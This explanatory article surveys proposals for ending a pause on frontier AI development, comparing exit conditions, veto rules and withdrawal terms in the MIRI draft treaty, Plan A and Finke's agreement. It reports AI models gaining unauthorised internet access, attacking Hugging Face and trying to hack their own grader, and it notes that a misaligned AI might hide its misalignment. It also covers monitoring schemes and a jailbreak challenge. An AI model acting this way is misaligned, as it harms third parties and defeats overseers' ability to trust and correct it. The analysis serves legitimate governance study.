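# Ending a Pause on AI Development: Exit Conditions, Unanimity, Reversibility and Who Decides

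## What a pause on AI development is and the ways one can end

A pause on AI development, or moratorium, is a restriction on building more capable AI that is meant to end, either on a set date or once some condition holds. Most proposals aim at frontier models, those at or near the highest level of capability anyone has reached, and leave ordinary uses of AI alone. Proponents worry that developers are making these systems more capable faster than anyone is learning to control them, and a pause would give people more time to learn how. As of early December 2026, no government has imposed a general pause and the leading companies have not agreed on one, although OpenAI and Anthropic have each held back some of their own training for weeks at a time.

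Unlike a permanent ban, a pause is meant to end. It therefore needs an exit clause, the part of a law or agreement that sets out when and how the restriction ends and who decides.

Under a slowdown, work continues at a lower speed. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) gives an early example, in which the leading developers could agree to limit the growth of AI capability to a certain rate per year. The same post sketches a licensing regime, in which an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would inspect and audit any project above a size threshold. A licensing body reviews models one at a time and lets a developer who meets the requirements go ahead, whereas under a pause no developer may go ahead until the restriction is lifted.

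A pause is not always clearly distinct from other kinds of regulation. A licensing body that never approves anything has in effect imposed a pause. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, describes a borderline case. Developers could pass each of a series of capability thresholds only after demonstrating sufficient safeguards, so a company that could not demonstrate them would in practice be paused.

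### What a pause restricts

A government that wants to slow or stop AI development can restrict chips, the computation that developers run on them, or research. Few companies can make the most advanced chips, so export and sales controls are workable, but they don't affect chips already in data centres. Research is harder to restrict because people can share an idea for a better training method by email.

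That leaves training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A common rule of thumb estimates it as six times the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, multiplied by the number of tokens, the word fragments it trains on. A model with a trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, enough to occupy tens of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Work on that scale is hard to hide, and OpenAI argued in 2023 that tracking compute and energy use could make international oversight workable. Compute is also especially useful for a pause because a developer knows roughly how much a training run will use before starting it, so a regulator can refuse the run in advance. Nobody can measure a model's capabilities until the model exists.

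Compute measures capability only indirectly. Suppose researchers halve the computation needed for a given level of performance each year. After three years, a cap fixed at 10²⁶ FLOP would allow a model that would have needed 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the start. To keep capability from rising, the cap would have to fall over time, or the pause would have to cover research as well.

People still disagree about what a pause should restrict. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, favours capping the compute that companies use for AI research and development. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, would rather have the government block models that pass certain capability levels without matching safeguards, with an agency setting the levels, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*. A compute cap is more practical now than it would have been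 a few years ago, because AI systems are doing more of the research and a cap can limit the chips they run on.

### Five ways a pause can end

- Developers meet its condition. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September 2026 after one of them gained unauthorised internet access, repaired its defences, and resumed on October 1, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported.
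- Its date arrives. Anthropic has promised not to use a new frontier model for capability research for 14 days after training it, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, and on day 15 the restriction lapses.
- Another regime replaces it. The halt that biologists called in 1974 on some recombinant-DNA experiments gave way to US government safety guidelines in 1976.
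- A party breaks or leaves it. The Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing in September 1961, ending a moratorium that it, the United States and Britain had observed since 1958.
- It hardens into a permanent ban. The International Whaling Commission voted in 1982 to halt commercial whaling, with a review due by 1990, and the halt still stands.

One company can run several pauses at once. In August 2026 OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on the models it was preparing to release. It held back its largest planned training run for longer, until it had more evidence that its models were behaving as intended, according to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*.

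In the September case, "condition met" meant that OpenAI had chosen the condition, run the tests and decided that it had passed. Two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had separately found weaknesses in the company's internal systems during a pilot review. OpenAI told them it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, and they said they had not verified the fixes, The Straits Times reported.

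### Two ways to get the ending wrong

Whoever decides when to end a pause can lift it while development is still unsafe (a mistaken lifting) or keep it in force after development has become safe (a mistaken continuation). Both kinds of harm appear in the opening pages of Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents (agents pursuing aims their makers did not intend) could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He also wrote that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. A needless delay would cause more losses of this kind.

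Let *p* be the probability that development is still unsafe, *L* the loss from lifting the pause if it is, and *C* the loss from continuing the pause if it isn't. Lifting the pause has the lower expected loss when *pL* is smaller than (1 − *p*)*C*, or equivalently when *p* is below *C*/(*L* + *C*). If a mistaken lifting would be 99 times as bad as a mistaken continuation, the pause should stay until the probability of danger falls below 1 percent.

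Imperfect tests make it hard to release safe systems while holding back unsafe ones. Suppose a test passes 95 percent of safe systems and 10 percent of unsafe ones. If a regulator requires a system to pass five independent tests of this quality, only one unsafe system in 100,000 gets through, but only 77 percent of safe ones do. Real tests share blind spots, so the protection would be weaker. Making the requirement stricter or looser only trades one error for the other. A better test can reduce both, which is a reason to spend a pause on the science of testing.

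A longer pause is not always safer. Chips and ideas can accumulate while it lasts, and this overhang could make the eventual lifting of the pause more abrupt.

### From six months to "pacing the frontier"

The best-known demand for a pause came in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not pause quickly. Laboratories and outside experts were to use the time to write shared safety protocols. The letter included no procedure for deciding whether six months had been enough, but no major laboratory stopped, so the question never came up.

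Amodei thinks the 2023 proposal made little sense at the time because nobody could have used the pause well. He wrote that studying the alignment of models that weak was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers have something to learn from. He believes spending an extra year or two on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. His argument is fair for research but weaker for institutions, because it also takes years to pass laws, train inspectors and negotiate treaties, and that work did not have to wait for dangerous models.

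Later campaigners asked for conditional bans instead of pauses with an end date. The October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, for example, called for a ban on AI that greatly exceeds human performance across essentially all cognitive tasks, until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public supports it. A conditional ban can last forever if nobody meets the condition, but a pause with an end date can expire before the work is done.

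In September 2026 the demand came from the heads of the companies themselves. In an essay published on September 12, Amodei gave two reasons for it. The first was that AI was by then speeding up the development of its own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second was an incident that summer in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets without being asked to, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to hack the system grading their work. His plan had three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

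Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", but Devor, in *Anthropic CEO calls for global AI slowdown to prevent internet 'swarm' threat*, reported that the essay also favoured a government-enforced pause. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the call, and Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella signalled agreement, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. They may not all have been agreeing to the same thing. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that Musk expected research to continue as before and suggested that companies could keep new capabilities from the public. His suggestion would limit the release of new capabilities but not their development.

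### The response from Washington

President Trump rejected the idea the next day. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he told reporters, and blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces", according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026) noted that he conceded some regulation was necessary but gave no specifics. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, opposed a moratorium, arguing that China would overtake the United States.

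David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, said instead that companies frightened by their unreleased models should "go ahead" and slow down, and told them to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission", according to WYSO. A company can stop its own training without permission, but it can't make its rivals stop on its own. OpenAI later complained that its September pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and that it had no way of knowing whether other laboratories were holding to similar standards. Companies that agree among themselves to slow down may also violate competition law, which is one reason Amodei wanted government support for his second step.

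China's state-run *Global Times* also criticized the proposal, describing it as an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

On September 29 Trump and six technology executives, including Amodei, Musk and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*, the companies agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check the controls, bring in an outside auditor and put a board committee in charge of the process. None of these commitments limits how fast or how far anyone may train. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Hindustan Times' *Multiple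 AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* notes that the accord is not legally enforceable, though it leaves room for later legislation.

### Where things stood in December 2026

On November 30, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei wrote that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that it is possible to build AI safely. He added that if Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise, it would stop. The argument about authoritarian states is a reason for democracies not to stop alone. It is much weaker against a pause that China also observed and that each side could verify, so his case depends heavily on his judgement that such a pause is unachievable.

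He instead proposed legislation: risk assessments, mandatory testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement and powers to control the pace of frontier development. The speed limit would be a waiting period, at first perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic voluntarily adopted its own 14-day waiting period and delayed its next model's pre-training, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks.

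Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated the effects these measures would have. Their median figures are uncertain and depend on their model of how AI progress accelerates.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research |
|---|---|
| 60–90 day waiting period, applied to every model improvement | about 2 months |
| 14-day waiting period, kept up throughout | about 2 weeks |

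They estimated that the six-week training delay would push back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by two or three days, and thought this was a slight underestimate. The effect is so small because Anthropic's other research continues.

Lifland disagrees with Amodei mostly about how long safety will take. Amodei hopes for a great deal from an extra year or two, but Lifland expects that very low risk will require many years of slowdown. That is far longer than the American lead over China, so he thinks an international deal will be needed. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate (his group's preferred deal is called Plan A). If the talks failed and China seemed set on racing regardless, the United States would resume, as slowly as it could without losing. His pause could therefore end while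 development was still unsafe, which he would accept as the lesser evil.

OpenAI published a proposal for capability limits within hours of Amodei's essay. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* observed that neither company proposed to stop development. They differed over who should decide, with Amodei looking to the law and OpenAI to standards shared among laboratories. Anthropic's training delay was due to run until January 2027. The company will extend it if it is not satisfied with its security progress by then, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

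## What current proposals say about ending a pause

OpenAI could end its September pause on its own judgement, but governments that paused together would have to agree on terms for ending their pause, preferably before it began. They would find little to copy in older treaties. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined the termination clauses of eight arms-control and environmental agreements, including the START treaty on nuclear arsenals and the Paris Agreement on climate, and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. The clauses mostly deal with a state that wants to leave early.

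A treaty limiting nuclear warheads can do without an end condition because nobody expects a warhead to become safe. But people who propose a pause on AI expect, or at least hope, that development will become safe. Their exit clause therefore has to specify what happens if nobody decides anything (the default), what condition ends the pause, who judges whether that condition holds, what vote it takes to lift the pause, and how a party can leave early.

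### Conditions without a procedure

The October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence gives only a condition for ending its ban. The ban would last until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build superintelligence "safely and controllably", and "strong public buy-in" (quoted in Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). It stays in place by default until both parts hold, so a technical breakthrough would not end it if the public remained hostile.

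Someone would still have to decide how large a majority of scientists counts as broad, and which scientists to ask. Finke expects that if American and Chinese AI experts were surveyed now on what the risks are and which methods would address them, there would be no clear majority. "The public" could mean the voters of one country or most people on Earth, and a government could measure their support by a poll, an election or a referendum. It would be unfair to expect a one-sentence petition to settle all this, and the vagueness probably helped tens of thousands of people to sign it. But if a legislature copied the sentence into law, each of these choices would move the end date, perhaps by decades.

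The campaign group PauseAI similarly wants governments to pause the training of the most powerful general AI systems until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. It would also have an international agency approve large training runs, so its proposal at least makes a body responsible for judging.

Barnett and Scher's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a global halt that would last until the field has "justified confidence" that progress can resume without catastrophic risk. They thought reaching this point could take decades of dedicated research. The standard is high but leaves open whose confidence matters. Later that year, both helped write a treaty that specifies whose judgment counts but omits the "justified confidence" standard.

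### A treaty with no end date

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction. They published their draft agreement in November 2025 as an example of how governments could carry out the Statement's ban. Countries that joined would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a quarter of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model, and require approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. They would also restrict research into better training methods.

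Article XV gives the treaty unlimited duration. The preamble mentions preventing superintelligence "under present conditions", which implies that conditions could change, but no article contains a test for whether they have.

Article III puts an Executive Council in charge, with the United States and China as its first members. The Council acts by consensus, so if the members can't agree on a change, the existing restrictions stay in force. A Coalition Technical Body does the daily work under a Director-General, whom the Council appoints for four years and can recall. Each Council member can veto the technical body's decisions.

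The parties could loosen the treaty by raising the compute limit, which Article IV lets the technical body modify, subject to the Council members' vetoes. As Finke points out, raising a compute limit far enough amounts to ending the agreement, so the pause could end through a series of technical adjustments without anyone declaring it over. Article XIV requires a formal amendment for fundamental changes of purpose, but it is hard to say how high the limit would have to be to count as one.

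A formal amendment would be the more open way to end the pause. The Council would circulate its proposal to all the parties with an explanation, and the amendment would take effect once the Council's members agreed, so two governments could end the pause for everyone. Other countries could suggest amendments, which the Council would have to consider but could reject. Without a clause giving the Council this power, the general law of treaties would require every party's consent, as shown by the articles Finke quotes from the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties.

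Scher and colleagues see the consensus requirement as a strength because it protects the treaty from short-term pressure to relax the limits. The requirement also lets either government prolong the pause after the other is convinced that development is safe. The Council can admit new members, and each would also have a veto.

If inaction would pose a security risk, Article III allows the Director-General to immediately change the compute limit, the size of chip cluster that needs monitoring, or the boundaries of restricted research. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it.

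Suppose researchers discover a training method that needs only a tenth of the usual computation. The Director-General cuts the limit from 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP, which keeps the permitted level of capability about where it was. If either the United States or China withholds approval, the limit returns to 10²⁴ after thirty days. Developers could then use the new method to lawfully train models that would previously have needed 10²⁵ FLOP, so restoring the old limit would weaken the pause.

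Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability has been falling by a factor of three each year. They rely on the research restrictions to stop that trend. They also rely on Article XIII, which lets the technical body test models and use the results to decide whether the limits need revising. The commentary on that article mostly discusses capabilities rising unexpectedly, for example because someone finds a better way to prompt an old model. The tests could also support loosening the limits, but the draft sets no score at which that would happen.

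The Council would invite all parties to a review conference three years after the treaty takes effect, and every three years after that, to assess whether the treaty was serving its purposes. Amendments would still need the Council's consensus, so a conference that ended in disagreement would leave the pause unchanged.

Article IV also provides for a small pause with a much clearer exit. If monitoring of a permitted training run reveals worrying behaviour, the technical body can halt that run, or a whole class of runs, until it judges that they can safely proceed. The same body orders and lifts the halt, subject to the usual vetoes.

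### What would justify lifting it

Scher and colleagues do suggest conditions for lifting the restrictions, but they put them in the main body of the paper and not in the treaty. They mention four:

- a strong alignment research field with a record, over several years, of solving the problems it takes on
- an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work
- strong controls on misuse and proliferation
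- a globally monitored AI development project that proceeds with caution

World leaders might also want progress on unemployment, concentration of power and geopolitical instability. Scher and colleagues leave the details open to debate, including whether every condition would have to hold.

The list omits public support, even though the draft is meant to show what the Statement's ban would look like in practice. Under the treaty, the American and Chinese governments could lift the pause against the wishes of their populations. Perhaps Scher and colleagues assume that governments would answer to their publics in the usual ways, but that assumption is much weaker for China than for the United States.

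Unlike the other conditions, the global development project describes what would replace the pause: a single supervised effort instead of a return to competition among companies. It is not evidence that superintelligence is safe. Finke warns that if a particular state had to join the project, that state could keep the agreement in force by staying out. He also doubts that many governments would want to create a body that might become more powerful than they are.

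The optional conditions could also prolong the pause long after the danger of losing control of AI has passed, if leaders made either of them a strict requirement. AI might put people out of work for as long as anyone uses it, and no government has ever eliminated the concentration of power.

Keeping all of this out of the treaty is defensible. Any technical test that diplomats wrote in 2025 would probably look naive within a few years, and Scher and colleagues say that many of their own numbers are guesses. But a treaty can require a standard without fixing a number. Article XII, for example, allows a state to sabotage or even bomb an illegal AI project as a last resort, but requires that state to publish the conditions under which it will stop. The treaty does not require anyone to publish conditions for ending the pause.

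An appendix sketches six stages by which the world might move towards the treaty and beyond it. In the fifth, people work on alignment and on AI's social effects, and in the sixth they build superintelligence safely. The appendix does not specify who would decide when the fifth stage is complete. This is a serious gap for a government thinking of joining, because the government would be giving up a technology of enormous value with no assurance about when the others would let it resume development. Finke notes that some people see the lack of agreement on exit terms as an obstacle to any treaty.

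Scher and colleagues write that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, so they prefer a design that can last for decades and that leaders could shorten later. They concede that the pause may not last that long, because leaders might conclude that a covert project was close to superintelligence and abandon the treaty to build superintelligence first. The pause would then end because the parties no longer trusted it to hold, whatever the state of alignment research.

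Other versions of an indefinite halt would wait for something else. The AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a list of suggestions for further research, calls such halts Plan S and lists several possible conditions for resuming: progress in alignment, lie detectors, human uploads (minds copied from brains into software) and the enhancement of human intelligence. Under the last condition, development could resume once people were better equipped to handle the problem, even if nobody had solved it yet.

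### A freeze partway through a slowdown

Lifland and his colleagues prefer Plan A to Plan S. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, sets out Plan A as a year-by-year scenario, offered as a recommendation, not a forecast. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. Without the agreement, it would have arrived in 2030, according to the project's announcement. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development under the plan would take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

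The plan includes more than one pause. A short halt follows the deal and ends in January 2030, once the participants are confident that they can prevent the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI. The AI Futures Project explains that if the participants lacked that confidence, they could stay paused past that date until they had it. The plan does need them to agree eventually on whether theft is preventable. This condition concerns security, so a country could meet it without having learned anything new about alignment.

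After the halt, companies keep training more capable models, but under a ceiling. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, describes this arrangement in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), but stresses that the interpretation is his own. Companies train and run their models in data centres that both governments can audit. The two countries raise the ceiling at the same time and at the same rate, so either could block an increase by refusing to take part.

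In the scenario, people stop raising AI capabilities in the mid-2030s, when AI systems are about as capable as the best human experts, as well as cheaper and faster. They set large numbers of these systems to work on alignment inside guarded data centres, and go no further until they are very certain that AI is aligned. This happens around 2040 in the scenario, but that date is not a deadline. According to the summary of an interview by Rodriguez and Cox (2026) with Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, the pause could continue indefinitely if alignment remained unsolved. Kokotajlo also expects several further halts on the way to superintelligence, some long enough for developers to restart training runs from scratch.

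It is less clear what evidence would justify resuming. During the freeze, AI systems from other companies and countries would watch for suspicious behaviour, and testers would keep attacking the data centres' defences. Good results would show that people could contain AI at about the level of a top expert, but Alexander does not think such measures could control superintelligence. Several years without incident would therefore not be enough to end the freeze. In the best case he imagines, researchers replace today's systems with a more mathematical kind of AI and prove that it is aligned, or at least that it will accept correction.

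In Alexander's account, the freeze also ends in two steps. First, once people are certain that the expert-level systems are aligned, governments give those systems the final say over a few critical matters, such as the launch of nuclear weapons, while humans keep running ordinary policy. The second step, building superintelligence, requires an even higher standard of proof, and Alexander would give the AI systems until 2100 to meet it if they thought they needed that long.

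So humans would judge whether to trust the expert-level systems, and those systems would then have a large part in judging when it was safe to go further. This may be sensible, since the systems would by then understand the problem better than anyone. But if people were wrong to trust them, the later and stricter judgement would offer no protection, because it would come from the same systems. People could make that mistake because, as Kokotajlo says in explaining why alignment takes so long, a misaligned AI that understood its situation might hide its misalignment until it no longer needed to.

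Under Plan A, each country regulates its own companies and the others verify what it does, so there is no single global regulator. The deal begins with the United States and China. Other countries with large AI programmes or a part in making chips join later, although Alexander describes them as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". Kokotajlo compares the working relationship to the one between the United States and the Soviet Union during the Second World War, with hundreds of officials on each side constantly in touch, rather than to a treaty that the parties sign before going home. This could let officials respond quickly to new evidence, but a government that suspected its partner of stalling would have less agreed text to appeal to than under the MIRI draft.

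The two plans differ most over whether AI should help meet the condition. Kokotajlo doubts that a decade would be enough if only humans did the research. He finds it plausible that a billion aligned AI researchers, thinking at a hundred times human speed, could finish in a few years. Scher and colleagues would stop AI development well before that level. They argue that the first systems able to do such research might be neither aligned nor controllable, and that relying on them would be an irresponsible gamble. Their pause would be safer while in force but would have to continue for much longer.

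How long an agreement can survive therefore matters a great deal. Friedman reports in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that, by the project's own analysis, the deal has roughly a 48 percent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. The scenario needs about that long to finish its work. If the estimate is roughly right, a plan that needs several decades looks doubtful, which is probably the best argument for using AI to speed up the research. The risk of collapse is also a reason for caution, because a collapse during the freeze would leave several countries with AI systems just below superintelligence.

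### A treaty that expires

Finke proposes that the agreement end after five years. He assumes that China and the NATO countries sign it and that it limits training compute, much as the MIRI draft does. During the five years, the parties set up a new organisation, which proposes conditions for relaxing the limit. Once the parties accept these conditions and someone meets one, the limit rises by one step. Meeting a termination condition would remove the limit altogether.

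Under Finke's agreement, the restriction would apply from the first day, but the terms for lifting it would be set later. He takes the idea of deferring terms from the 1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, whose parties committed themselves to research because they were not yet sure enough to commit to particular measures. He thinks a few years under the limit would help the organisation write better conditions, because it could see how the limit affected safety research. The conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic changes to society. Finke grades several possible conditions but does not recommend any in particular.

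The organisation proposes conditions and, once the parties have accepted them, determines whether developers have met them. Finke expects some governments to worry about AI much more than others, and wants to prevent the organisation from imposing terms that are too lax for some or too strict for others. If the parties have not agreed on conditions after five years, they may extend the treaty by two years or terminate it, by agreement in either case.

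He does not say what happens if they agree on neither. Since the agreement "should end after 5 years", it would presumably lapse. A government that wanted to resume racing could then reject every proposal, refuse the extension and wait. Under the MIRI draft, a government could instead keep the pause going by refusing to agree, so whom a veto helps depends on what happens by default.

Finke offers a variation that requires only a chosen group of signatories to consent to the next phase, for cases where unanimity seems too unlikely. This would make deadlock less likely, provided the parties could agree at the outset on whose consent counted. But the United States and China would presumably both insist on being in the group, and a dispute between them could block the next phase as easily as it could under unanimity.

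Five years may also be too short. Kokotajlo's median estimate is that companies will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. A five-year agreement signed in 2027 would expire in 2032. If the parties had accepted no conditions by then, companies that had been perhaps a year or two from automating their research could continue, quite possibly with many more chips. The two-year extension would only delay this to 2034. But Finke's clause protects governments from being trapped in an endless pause, which might persuade more of them to sign, and that could matter more than the pause's length.

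### Leaving early

Finke and the MIRI draft both allow a country to withdraw because of "extraordinary events", a phrase taken from older arms treaties. Under the MIRI draft, these events must have threatened the country's supreme interests, and the country decides for itself whether they have. The two proposals differ greatly in how much notice a withdrawing country must give.

Finke recommends letting signatories withdraw on four months' notice, so that they can resume development in time to stay ahead of a country outside the agreement. He is worried about a country that was far behind but acquires enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts to build a data centre. He chose four months because the fastest such construction so far took around that long. The notice period also depends on how well the signatories can monitor or block other countries' chip purchases. If no outside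 country had a realistic chance of catching up, he would leave out the withdrawal clause.

Scher and colleagues treat a country that leaves their proposed treaty as a danger, so leaving would not lawfully release it from the pause. The country would have to give twelve months' notice and spend that year helping the others make sure that it will be unable to build dangerous AI. It would have to hand over or disable every chip cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025), along with its equipment for making advanced chips. After leaving, it could still face sabotage or military action if there were credible evidence that it was working towards superintelligence.

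Such terms might well bind a small country. The United States or China seems much less likely to spend a year handing over its data centres after deciding that its supreme interests required it to leave. Scher and colleagues admit that withdrawal terms are difficult to enforce, and mention North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. They discuss building shared kill switches into the chips, but leave these out of their draft.

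Plan A calls for destroying all data centres built since the deal began if the deal breaks down, regardless of who owns them. Kokotajlo worries that the race could otherwise restart with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as before. Plan A would return every country to roughly where it stood when the deal began, whereas under the MIRI draft only the country that leaves loses its chips.

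### The terms side by side

The row for Plan A describes the freeze in the mid-2030s and not the shorter halt that follows the deal.

| Proposal | If nobody decides | Condition for lifting | Who judges | Vote needed | Leaving early |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Ban continues | Broad scientific consensus on safety, and strong public buy-in | Not specified | Not specified | Not applicable, as it is a petition |
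| MIRI draft treaty | Pause continues | None in the treaty; four suggestions in the paper | Executive Council, informed by the technical body's tests | Consensus of the Council (at first the US and China) | 12 months' notice and surrender of chip clusters |
| Plan A | Freeze continues | Very high certainty that AI is aligned | US and China, later with heavy use of AI advice | In effect, agreement between the US and China | Breakdown of the deal triggers destruction of newer data centres |
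| Finke's agreement | Appears to lapse after five years | A new organisation proposes conditions within five years | The new organisation | Agreement of the parties, or of a chosen group | 4 months' notice |

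## What would have to be shown before a pause is lifted

Finke would give a new organisation up to five years to write the conditions for raising the compute limit, and the MIRI draft leaves the conditions to its Executive Council. A government deciding whether to sign would want at least a rough idea of what evidence will count. The condition must be possible to meet, since otherwise the pause becomes a ban, but hard enough for companies to meet that the pause still protects people.

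### Four criteria for a good condition

Finke judges a condition by four criteria. The most important is accuracy, or how well the condition tracks whether people have actually dealt with the risks. An accurate condition has to withstand companies that try to meet its wording but not its purpose, and opponents of AI who want the pause to continue even after development has become safe. The second is whether the condition preserves sovereignty, because a government whose view of AI changes will want a plausible way out. The third is verifiability, or whether all the parties can tell when someone has met the condition, which requires a clear definition and evidence they all trust. The least important is precedent, or whether similar conditions have worked in earlier treaties.

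This ranking assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s, and also expect large economic gains from it. Finke thinks governments with weaker fears would give more weight to sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. He grades seven types of condition:

| Type of condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
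| No condition (the pause ends only if all parties consent) | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| A period without AI incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| Conditions to be written later | N/A | High | N/A | Medium |

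"Preparedness" covers both technical safety research and society's ability to cope with AI. A few of the grades are debatable. In his text, Finke rates the precedent for setting no exit condition as low, not medium. He gives a fixed time limit low accuracy partly because developers who expect the pause to lapse could use it to prepare to race.

No type of exit condition is both highly accurate and easy to verify. Anyone can check whether a date has passed, but the date has no connection with whether AI is safe. Anthropic's delay to its next model shows the same problem on a small scale. The company said it had found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security issues, as Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. An auditor could count the fixes but couldn't tell from the count how many weaknesses remain, which is what matters to anyone worried about theft.

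Finke doesn't add up his grades, but the totals show how much the ranking depends on the weight given to each criterion. If low, medium and high score 1, 2 and 3 and all four criteria count equally, the fixed time limit comes first with 9 points, ahead of preparedness with 8. If accuracy counts four times, sovereignty three times, verifiability twice and precedent once, preparedness leads with 23 points and the time limit has 19. So governments that are only mildly worried may well settle for a fixed time limit, even if they agree with all of Finke's grades.

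### Candidate conditions and how to game them

Progress in preparedness could mean many things, and Finke thinks no single measure of it would be enough.

Governments could appoint a council of AI safety researchers and lift the pause when the council approved. Finke considers asking the council how likely a catastrophe such as human extinction is over the next 25 years, with and without the pause. (His wording would end the pause if it was substantially lowering the risk, which must be a slip.) This question covers every risk at once, but a government that worried mainly about unemployment, or was more cautious than the council, might not accept the answer. The council could more easily agree on whether a particular alignment method works, though a yes would settle less. The choice of judges matters at least as much as the question. A company that wanted the pause lifted could hire much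 of the field and pay for studies of the most promising methods, while someone who wanted the pause to continue could fund dissenters, since a loud minority can prevent a consensus.

Scher and colleagues suggest a multi-year record of solved alignment problems. This would be harder to fake than an opinion, but researchers choose their own problems. If the pause depended on their success rate, those who wanted it lifted would pick easy problems, and those who wanted it to continue would keep adding hard ones. Finke suggests a fixed list, similar to the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. That would prevent both once the list was settled, but it would commit everyone to the problems that seemed important when it was written.

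Mathematical guarantees would be the strongest evidence. Finke describes a 2023 proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro in which researchers would use interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, to extract the algorithm that a trained model has learned. They would then write the safety requirements in a formal language and attach a proof, which a computer could check, that the algorithm meets them. Many AI developers consider this intractable. Even if they are wrong, a proof is useful only if the requirement it covers matters for safety. A developer in a hurry could prove something trivial, such as that a model never prints a particular list of chemical formulas. An opponent of lifting the pause could insist on a formal definition of harm, which nobody is likely to produce. Finke would also require the guarantee to cover systems that provide a good share of AI's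 economic benefit, because otherwise proving a toy system safe would be enough to lift the pause.

A more practical condition is that a model withstand adversarial testing, in which people are paid to make it misbehave. Finke's example is a 2025 test of constitutional classifiers, filters meant to stop a model from giving harmful answers. Over 3,000 hours, no tester found a way to get harmful answers to all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people managed it within five days.

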